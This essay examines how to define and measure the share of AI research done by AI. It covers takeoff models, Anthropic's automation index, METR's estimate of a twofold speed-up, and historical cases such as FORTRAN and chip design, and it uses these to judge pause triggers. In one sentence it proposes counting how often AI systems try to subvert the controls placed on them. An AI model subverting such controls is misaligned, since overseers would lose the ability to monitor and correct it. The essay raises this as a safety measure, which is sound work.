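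The paper's starting *r* ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. Its simulations give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers, especially the ceiling, which is largely a guess.

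Both papers calculate *r* without an automation share because they start from the point where all research tasks are already automated. An *r* of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a company that has automated 90% of its research tasks is close to an explosion. Judging that requires knowing ε at 90%, which depends on what the remaining 10% of tasks are and how much they slow down the rest.

### Why growth stayed steady through long automation

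Economists have had to explain a similar pattern in the whole economy, where machines have taken over one task after another for two centuries, yet growth per person in the richest countries has been fairly steady for most of that time. One explanation, which leaves automation out, is that ideas get harder to find, so a growing number of researchers can produce a constant rate of growth, as in the last column of the ε table. According to Forethought's appendix, this model is popular because it explains why growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. The model assumes that every doubling of research effort brings the same number of doublings in output. Eth and Davidson admit that most of the evidence for this is speculative or indirect. The model also implies that growth would slow if the number of researchers stopped rising.

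The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model production, or research, as a set of many tasks that machines gradually take over. Growth can remain steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks in each period.

Suppose that in each decade machines take over half of the work people still do and finish it almost instantly, while people spend all their time on the rest. After one decade, 50% of the original work is automated and output has doubled. After two, the share is 75% and output is four times its original level. Over the next three decades the share rises to 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%, and output rises to 8, 16 and 32 times its original level. Output keeps doubling every decade, with no acceleration after the share passes 90%. Automating a fraction f of the work speeds it up by at most 1/(1 − f), and each decade in this example applies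 that limit with f = 1/2 to the work that people still do.

In this example, if machines took over half of the remaining work every five years instead of every ten, output would double every five years. If the time between halvings kept shrinking, growth would accelerate. Detecting this from the automated share of a frozen basket would require tracking how fast the unautomated part was shrinking. A rise from 96.9% to 98.4% halves that part and so doubles output, just as the first rise from 0 to 50% does.

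Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti returned to the question in 2026 with an explanation based on weak links. A weak link is a task that holds back the whole because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for it. A car factory with too few tyres does not gain much from extra engines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, growth depends less and less on the tasks that machines do extremely well and more and more on the slowest tasks. The compiler is an extreme case, since after the first gain, further increases in its speed made almost no difference to the programmer.

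Forethought's August paper assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the labour of AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose the two inputs count equally, and labour increases 900-fold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, the effective research input rises by a factor of 30, the square root of 900. If researchers and experiments are instead needed in fixed proportions, like engines and tyres in a car, and experiments are already scarce, it does not rise at all. A later section covers whether computing power limits AI research this strictly.

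The main objection to forecasting from weak links is that in the past they were mostly tasks that only people could do, and automated researchers are meant to take over exactly these tasks. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not rearrange themselves when someone inserts a rod that absorbs neutrons. Eth and Davidson also expect workarounds. For example, automated researchers short of chips could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. But people have looked for ways around weak links for two centuries, and the steady growth that economists observe already includes the effects of their success.

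Machines have also never taken over the last task. In the example with halvings, people still do about 3% of the work after 50 years. If machines then took over that 3% in a single step, people's speed would no longer limit output. Research effort would rise in proportion to machine speed, and ε would jump from near zero to 1. Nobody could have predicted this from the previous 50 years of growth.

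## 2025 and 2026: AI companies publish the share of research done by AI

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. How accurate the forecast looks depends on whose code one counts, as with the usage figures for FORTRAN in 1958.

As a forecast about all code, it was far too high. Even in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced only 4.5% of the public commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. AI's total share was higher, because other companies' tools also wrote code and code pasted from a chatbot carries no label, but it was surely below 90% in September 2025.

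The forecast came closer to being right for Anthropic's own code. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Fifteen months later its share was over 80%, or at least 90% on the broader count that the company's leaders use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the higher figure, while The Next Web reported 80% for the same announcement.

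Comparing companies is harder still. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, when Anthropic's share was in the low single digits. The gap is more likely to exist because Google counted the short suggestions that programmers accept while typing, and Anthropic did not, than because Google's programmers relied on AI many times more.

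Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that examined Amodei's forecast, guessed that if AI writes 90% of a company's code, its programmers get less than twice as much done, rather than the ten times that writing only a tenth of the code might suggest. Its reason was that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

For example, if a programmer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now writes 20 and AI writes 180, the AI share is 90%. If the first 100 of those 200 lines do the old job and each of the rest is worth a tenth as much, the programmer's output has risen by 10%. If the programmer instead still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 equally useful ones, the AI share is again 90%, but output has risen tenfold.

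### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

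At METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research the extra code could represent. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI does not help with the other half, and that the two kinds of work combine like this:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

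This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The true value is unknown, but Kwa found that it makes little difference. If more code cannot easily replace other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must be coding enormously faster, and they gain from the time this frees. If code easily replaces other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up can explain the eightfold rise.

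| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The elasticity cannot be zero in this model. If it were, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions, as cars need engines and tyres. Then even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

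That conclusion depends on the assumption that the new code is of the same kind as the old, which is the weakest point of the calculation. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa takes a value in the middle, which cuts the eightfold rise to about 4.4. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, the gain in research output is then between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and some write more just because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and other people at METR disagree with it.

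The same figures show that once AI writes most of the code, its share is a poor guide to how much code is produced. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of their code, Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much per person as in the years before 2025. Two quarters later they merged eight times the pre-2025 amount. If people had written as much by hand as they did before 2025, AI's share would have risen from 60% to 87.5% while code per person more than tripled.

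Even a reliable figure for output per researcher would not give the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace rises roughly as the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labour. By this rule, a labour speed-up of 2.8 times makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a speed-up of about 3.5 times, which Kwa thinks would basically require more than 90% of coding to be automated.

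Other estimates of the labour gain needed to double the pace of progress are much higher. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or about 40 times if staff really were four times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fortyfold gain would speed up progress more than sevenfold. Depending on the estimate, the same labour gain could mean that the pace had already doubled or that it was far from doubling.

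### Lists of research tasks

Writing code is only part of AI research, so in 2026 people began to list the other tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. The database is too coarse to describe AI research. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

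Epoch divided the work of an AI company's researchers into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One group of tasks, for instance, covers watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. Epoch split a task in two if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It then rated each task by how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
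|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch hopes that an improved version could produce a single number to track over time, but warns that the ratings are quite subjective. It also doubts that a list of what people do now will remain the right one. AIs doing research might not need to write memos summarising their results if they can share them another way, and they might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

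Unlike Epoch, Anthropic had a record of what its staff did. It published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company sampled its employees' working weeks and divided them into about 15,000 tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories, called nodes, and froze the set in July 2026. The index places the work on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement, with "collaborates" and "leads" among the levels in between.

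Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

These three results come from one basket at one date, but a pause trigger set at 90% would have fired on only one of them. AI does over 90% of the research if taking part counts as doing it, 26% if it has to lead, and none if it has to work alone. A rule that names a percentage therefore also has to name a level of AI involvement, and the choice of level makes more difference than whether the threshold is 80% or 90%.

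The levels also give a rough indication of how much time people save. When AI collaborates on a task, the task still takes up somebody's time, because a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. The compiler wrote machine instructions fully autonomously and did nothing else, whereas Claude in 2026 took part in nearly all of the measured work but did none of it alone. The method may partly explain why no work was measured as fully autonomous, because a sample of people's weeks could easily miss work that had stopped needing people before July.

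The share rose from under 1% to 26% within a few months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that Claude will take over the remaining tasks as easily as it took over the first quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out, so the tasks Claude took over first were probably the easier ones.

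Along with the index, Anthropic published measurements of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures.

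Other indicators don't use lists of tasks. A company could report how its research budget divides between computing power and salaries, how researchers divide their time, or how often AI systems try to subvert the controls on them. The budget split is useful because accountants already record it. If a company spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on computing, the capital share, meaning the share spent on computing, is 70%. That share should rise as machines replace people, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger experiments without automating anything.

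### Measures of speed in the same months

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Its public report in August described a considerable speed-up that was still less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a longer, private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's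 early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators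 were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

The table sets Anthropic's shares and output figures beside these estimates of speed.

| When (2026) | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Research work that Claude leads | under 1% |
| March | Staff's own estimate of their output, compared with no AI | 4 times |
| May | Merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% |
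| April to June | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| August | Pace of progress, Anthropic's public statement | less than 2 times |
| September | Research work at "collaborates" or above | over 90% |
| September | Research work that Claude leads | 26% |
| October | Pace of progress, METR's estimate | 1.9 times |

By the end of October, AI took part in more than 90% of the measured research, and Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A 90% share allows any speed-up from one to ten times, so nobody could have worked out the twofold figure from the share. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

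METR's estimate is also limited because it covers well-specified tasks, where Claude is strongest. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, though selecting the researchers' mistakes made their choices easier to beat.

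Comparing one period with another also cannot distinguish a one-off jump from the start of continuing acceleration. A tool that doubled researchers' output once and a feedback loop that had just started could both produce a figure of 1.9. Evidence about bottlenecks would help to tell them apart. METR saw none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to go faster. In January, Toner and colleagues had complained that information about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. They judged the existing evidence, including test scores, insufficient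 for measuring or forecasting the trend.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), the company meets the threshold if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

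Whether AI has doubled the pace depends on whether the measure counts only AI's contribution and which baseline it uses. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7, which is below the threshold, while the total is within the margin of error of 2. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after Claude Code came out, so AI may already have been speeding up the later part of it. In that case, the acceleration since the years without much help from AI is larger than 1.9. A measure of speed needs a frozen starting period, much as a share needs a frozen basket, but the range of reasonable answers here is about 1.4 to 3, much narrower than the automation index's range of zero to over 90%.

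The latest proposal for pacing AI development relies on measures such as pretraining loss, rather than on a share or a speed. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss. He suggested that companies adopt common limits on such measures, and that each company stay within a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December with Anthropic's own curve and with reservations about using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stop at an agreed loss and go on making its models better at research.

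## What the old cases show about automation shares

In September 2026, Anthropic's index gave three automation shares for the same research, from zero to over 90%, depending on how much of a task Claude had to do before the task counted. Automation shares are similarly hard to measure for compilers and chip design software, but these cases are decades old, so we can check which ways of counting would have given a useful warning and which would have given a false alarm.

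Anyone measuring the share of work that machines do has to choose a unit, how much weight to give each item, the date of the task list, and what counts as work.

### Unit, weights, date and boundary

An automation share might be measured in machine instructions, hours of labour, money, or the value of the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats a fall in the number of researchers at an AI company, or a rise in the share of its research budget spent on computing, as a possible sign of automation.

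Neither sign would have been reliable for compilers. The number of programmers kept growing after compilers had taken over translation, and the computing share can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. If a computing centre spends half its budget on the machine and half on programmers, and the price of the machine then falls by 90%, the computing share drops from 50% to 9%, even though the compiler does the same work as before. Chan and colleagues advise companies to combine several measures.

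Estimates of automation also depend on whether researchers rate whole occupations or the separate tasks within them. Epoch AI's review of automation forecasts includes a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne that asked AI researchers which occupations computers could take over. That study led to the much-quoted finding that about half of US employment was at high risk. Most later studies that rated tasks instead found a smaller share at high risk, because rating a job as a whole hides the parts of it that a machine can't do. One put the share at 9% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, though the difference in countries makes the comparison inexact.

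Weights can change a share just as much. Suppose a computing centre in 1957 has two programs. One, written by hand, has 10,000 instructions and runs once, for an hour. The other, produced by FORTRAN, has 500 instructions and runs for an hour every night for a month. FORTRAN's share is 5% if all instructions count equally, and 97% if they are weighted by the machine time they use. Backus reported FORTRAN's share of instructions, while General Motors reported its share of the machine's load.

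The date of the task list matters because programmers' tasks change. A list from 1955 includes keeping track of index registers, which almost no programmer today would think to mention.

The boundary separates the work from everything around it. Hopper and the FORTRAN group probably drew it in different places. In chip design, it is unclear whether copying a finished block counts as designing it, or whether developing a new manufacturing process is part of the work. People also move the boundary as tools improve. If "programming" always means whatever people still have to write, as Parnas's remark about automatic programming implies, machines can never do any of it.

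### One compiler, four shares

Suppose a program took 100 hours to write in 1955, with 75 spent translating it into machine code and 25 spent working out the method and checking the results. A compiler that removes 70 hours of translation cuts the total to 30 hours.

In an invented example with round numbers, 30 hours of work today produces a much larger program, which would take 1,000 hours to write by hand in machine code. The compiler accounts for only part of that difference, and much of the rest comes from libraries of ready-made code and faster computers.

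| Basket | What the compiler does | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions in today's program | writes practically all of them | about 100% |
| Hours of the 1955 job | saves 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Hours that today's program would take by hand | saves 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
| Tasks that programmers now call their work | none of them | about 0% |

All four figures are correct. A pause trigger set at 90% would fire if it were based on instructions or hand-coding hours, but not if it were based on the 1955 job or a survey of programmers today.

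The 70% and 97% figures are for the same compiler applied to different programs. The higher figure overstates the labour saved, because hardly anyone would have paid for 1,000 hours of hand coding. The same flaw affects the chip industry's estimate that a portable device would have cost $7.7 billion to design with 1990 methods.

Counting value avoids this problem, but only if someone can say what the larger program is worth. Suppose its buyer would have paid for at most 200 hours of hand coding to get it. If it now takes 30 hours to write, the automation share is 85%. That figure depends on a guess about what the buyer would have paid for without compilers.

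### Why one of the shares is zero

Compilers now translate programs at a keystroke, so programmers no longer list translation as work, and an automation share based on their list no longer includes it. Programmers filled the hours that the compiler freed with other work. Economists often describe production as a set of tasks that technology divides between people and machines. *Tasks at Work* (2026) defines automation as equipment or software taking over tasks people used to do, and treats the creation of new tasks for people as a separate kind of technological change. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of old tasks a displacement effect and the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage a reinstatement effect.

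Suppose that every year machines take over a tenth of what people are doing, and people fill the free time with new tasks. After ten years, people still do about 35% of the original tasks, and machines do the other 65%. A survey that year would find people working full weeks on tasks that machines don't do.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues tried to measure how much work is new in this sense. US census clerks classify people's descriptions of their jobs using an index of some 35,000 titles. When clerks keep coming across a title that fits nowhere in the index, Census Bureau managers decide whether to add it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded changes that were only new wordings. For instance, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because "software developer" was already there.

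"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added to the Census Bureau's occupation index since 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. "Engineer computer application" was added in the 1970 edition and "artificial intelligence specialist" in the 2000 edition. "Circuit layout designer" was added in the 1990 edition, just after the decade in which software began to place and wire circuits, and some people with that title presumably worked with that software.

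The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. If 40 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 40% of its workers hold them. When they checked this method against detailed records from 1940, occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but the difference was smaller than they had assumed. Workers with new titles may also still do some old tasks. For example, people who install solar panels do much of what electricians did before.

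The Census Bureau does not systematically delete titles that have died out, since they might come back. The index therefore records new kinds of work but, as Autor and colleagues warn, cannot measure obsolescence, which is the more serious gap for an automation share. New work also reaches the index late. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

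Automating old tasks does not automatically create new ones for people. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations, to separate inventions that extend what an occupation can produce from inventions that do its tasks. New job titles appeared where inventions extended an occupation's output. Inventions that only took over tasks did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment. The compiler did both, because it took over the coder's job and made it practical to write programs that nobody would have attempted before. Acemoglu and Restrepo think that in recent decades automation has displaced workers from tasks faster, while the creation of new tasks for them has slowed. So a survey of current work could show an automation share near zero for a long time because people keep finding new tasks, and then a rapid rise if they stop.

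### Why cheap output raises a share

Other shares are too high because total output isn't fixed. When a tool makes one kind of output easier to produce, people ask for more of it, as Anthropic's staff did with code. The same thing could have happened with FORTRAN. Suppose a computing centre's programmers write 20,000 instructions a month by hand. When the centre gets a compiler, its scientists take a one-day course and start writing FORTRAN for calculations they used to skip. The compiler turns their statements into 80,000 instructions a month. FORTRAN's share is now 80%, but the programmers still write 20,000 instructions a month by hand.

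Backus's 1958 figure was that more than half of the instructions for the 704 came from FORTRAN, and some of the growth behind it may have been of this kind. Backus gives no count of instructions before and after FORTRAN, so it is impossible to tell how much of the compiler's output replaced hand coding and how much added to it.

Google's figures are ambiguous in the same way. Chan and colleagues cite the company's more recent report that AI generates 50% of its new code, which could mean that AI has replaced half of its programmers' typing or none of it.

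If a programmer dictated a program to a chatbot line by line, the AI would type 100% of the code but save the programmer almost no work.

Together, these distortions make an undated automation share easy to manipulate, even with accurate reporting. A company that wants to look advanced can count all the code its tools produce, and one that wants to avoid a pause can survey the work its staff still do.

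### How price statisticians handle it

Statisticians who measure inflation have faced the same problem for more than a century, because households keep changing what they buy, partly in response to the price changes being measured.

Suppose a household buys 50 loaves of bread at $1 and 10 bags of coffee at $5, for $100 in total. A year later bread costs $1.10 and coffee costs $10. The same shopping now costs $155, so prices have risen by 55% on this fixed basket. By then, though, the household has probably cut down on coffee and started to buy tea, which isn't in the basket. Statisticians can deal with this by using a chained basket, which means drawing up a new basket every year, measuring each year's price rise on that year's basket, and multiplying the rises together. If prices on the second basket go up by 2%, the rise over the two years is 1.55 × 1.02, or about 58%.

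Both methods give a definite number, but the numbers often differ. Economists argue about which method is better for which purpose, though few conclude that inflation does not exist. New products are still hard to account for. The US consumer price index did not include mobile phones until 1998, some fifteen years after they went on sale, so it missed the years when their price fell fastest.

Both methods also work for automation shares. If the basket of tasks is fixed in 1955, the compiler's tasks stay in it, so the share can't drop to zero just because people have forgotten about them. Large amounts of easily produced new code can't raise the share either, because that code isn't in the basket.

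A chained share would take the work people do at the start of each year and measure how much of it machines take over by the end. If machines take over 10% in the first year and 20% of the work people do at the start of the second, people are left with 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the chained share is 28%.

Statisticians comparing two distant dates sometimes calculate the answer with both the old basket and the new one, then take the geometric mean. In the example, the compiler makes the 1955 program 3.3 times as quick to write, a share of 70%, and today's program 33 times as quick, a share of 97%. The geometric mean of the two speedups is about 10.5, which corresponds to a share of 90.5%. So an accepted averaging method puts the compiler just over a 90% threshold, although the old basket alone puts it well below.

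### A basket fixed in 2020

AI already has a fixed basket of tasks. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. To define these percentages, Davidson weighted each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people made doing it.

In a hypothetical two-person economy, a programmer paid $100 an hour spent 1,000 hours of 2020 coding and 1,000 hours in meetings, and an assistant paid $50 an hour spent 2,000 hours answering letters. Each of the three tasks accounted for $100,000 in wages, so each has a weight of one-third. An AI that can code and answer letters can do 67% of tasks by weight. The figure is still 67% in 2035, even if nobody has been paid to do either task for years.

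Freezing the weights matters because spending on a task tends to shrink relative to other spending once machines do it. Davidson notes this effect for the whole economy. If the weights were updated to current spending, automating a task would reduce its weight in the share that is meant to measure automation. The compiler's work would be weighted at the few cents of computer time that a translation costs.

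Davidson includes every part of a job that people could do remotely or that they do with their brains. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but the physical labour of fixing it doesn't. AI counts as able to do a task if it would be profitable for organisations to make the necessary changes, and if they could do so within a year by making it a priority. So the share describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of the same model, describes the weights slightly differently, as each task's share of output in 2020.

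Some of the model's milestones also require enough computing power to replace everybody who does a task. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that this requirement can become harder to meet even though the basket stays the same. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones to replace them. If those people then spend more time coding, it takes more AI to replace them at coding.

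Davidson acknowledges that the economy does not literally have a fixed basket of tasks, and that AI will itself help to introduce new ones. The percentage of tasks AI can do would also be hard to measure in practice. Davidson expects the model's quantities to have meaningful real-world counterparts, but says that most are not straightforward to measure, at least for now. A pause trigger needs a share that is measurable as well as clearly defined. Anthropic has shown that a single company can make some progress towards measuring a share by sampling its own employees' weeks, but its basket covers only that company's staff, and no outsider chose it.

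### What a frozen basket would have shown

The chip industry's cost model in effect measures automation against 1990, because it compares the labour a chip needs with the labour it would have needed using that year's methods. The share of labour saved is 1 − 4,000/G, where G is the number of gates a designer completes in a year. That share was 56% in 1995, reached 90% in 1997, passed 99% in 2007 and was 99.7% in 2009.

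A 90% trigger on this basket would therefore have fired in 1997, and a halt then would have been a response to a false alarm. Chips kept improving at about their old rate, and only because the industry kept adding researchers.

But whether the trigger fires depends on whether copying counts as automation. Reusing small blocks raised output per designer more than fourfold and made the share jump to 90%, which would have set off the trigger twelve years before the end of the series. Without the gains from reuse and from repeating identical processors, productivity rose only about eightfold between 1990 and 2009, and the share stops at 88%, too low to set it off.

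No similar table exists for programming, so estimating the automation share of a basket of tasks fixed in 1955 is partly guesswork. If the basket held only translation, the compiler would have raised that share to 93% in the example above (70 of 75 hours), and a 90% trigger would have fired as soon as most programmers used FORTRAN.

If the basket covered the whole job, the compiler alone would have brought the automation share to 70%. Of every 100 hours, 30 would have remained, and other tools had to remove 20 of those to reach 90%. By the 1970s they had probably done so for many of the programs on a 1955 list, because a lot of these were standard scientific calculations, such as solving simultaneous equations, and a programmer could by then call a tested library routine instead of working out the method again. The closest thing to a measurement is Parnas's small 1972 exercise, which a programmer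 in 2003 could do in about a fortieth of the original time. For a basket containing only that exercise, the share in 2003 was 97.5%. If the improvement was steady, the share passed 90% around 1991, and there was no runaway progress in programming then either.

A basket that is renewed every year avoids these false alarms, but its automation share may never reach 90% or 100%. In the earlier case, where machines take over a tenth of people's current work each year and people move on to new tasks, the share on the yearly basket stays at 10% for as long as this continues, while the share on the frozen basket rises steadily and passes 90% in the 22nd year.

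Suppose instead that after year 20, machines take over 20% of people's work in the next year, then 40%, then 80%. The table compares the two histories.

| Year | Frozen basket, steady pace | Frozen basket, speeding up | Yearly basket, steady pace | Yearly basket, speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 10% | 10% |
| 21 | 89.1% | 90.3% | 10% | 20% |
| 22 | 90.2% | 94.2% | 10% | 40% |
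| 23 | 91.1% | 98.8% | 10% | 80% |

A 90% trigger on the frozen basket fires in year 21 if something very dramatic is happening, only one year earlier than if nothing is. On the yearly basket, the same trigger has not fired even in year 23, when machines take over four-fifths of people's work in twelve months. Chaining the yearly figures doesn't help, because with these numbers the chained share equals the frozen share.

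The change in the yearly figures from one year to the next distinguishes the two histories, but a rule triggered only at 90% doesn't take that change into account. The figures also depend on a fresh and honest survey every year. If a company left out the tasks that AI had just taken over, or padded the list with trivial new ones, the figures would no longer show the acceleration.

A frozen basket of tasks also eventually stops registering further automation. If the 1955 basket is now 99% automated, AI that did every remaining task in it would raise that share by one percentage point. Most of what an AI researcher does today, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble, is not in that basket.

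### Which claim survives

Davidson's model uses a well-defined automation share to bound the gain in output. Automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), the factor in Amdahl's law. If AI then does far more of the automated tasks than people did, the extra output partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. The size of this effect depends on how easily one task substitutes for another. With Davidson's best guess for that substitutability, output grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

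| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The range of possible speedups widens as the automation share rises, so the share is least informative at the high values where a trigger would use it. Amdahl's limit of a tenfold speedup at a 90% share assumes that extra output from the machines is useless. Compilers were close to that case, because more machine instructions could not make up for a missing method or a wrong formula. A 70% share gives a range of 3.3 to 37 times, and General Motors' total saving was a factor of 2.5.

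The model's forecasts are similarly wide. In 2023 its median estimate was that AI would take 4.3 years to go from being able to automate 20% of research tasks in software and hardware to being able to automate all of them. The middle 80% of the simulations ran from 1.6 to 14.6 years. Davidson called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% would be too low a starting point, because a few one-off successes such as automated driving could reach it. In 1950s programming, the compiler was a one-off success that raised the automated share far above 5%.

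Automation shares are therefore ill-defined only when they are given without a basket. "AI does 90% of the research" is a measurement only when somebody states the unit, the weights, the date, the boundary, and how much of a task AI has to do for the task to count as automated. A regulator can write all of this into a rule, as statisticians do for inflation, and a company could not then choose whichever share suited it that year.

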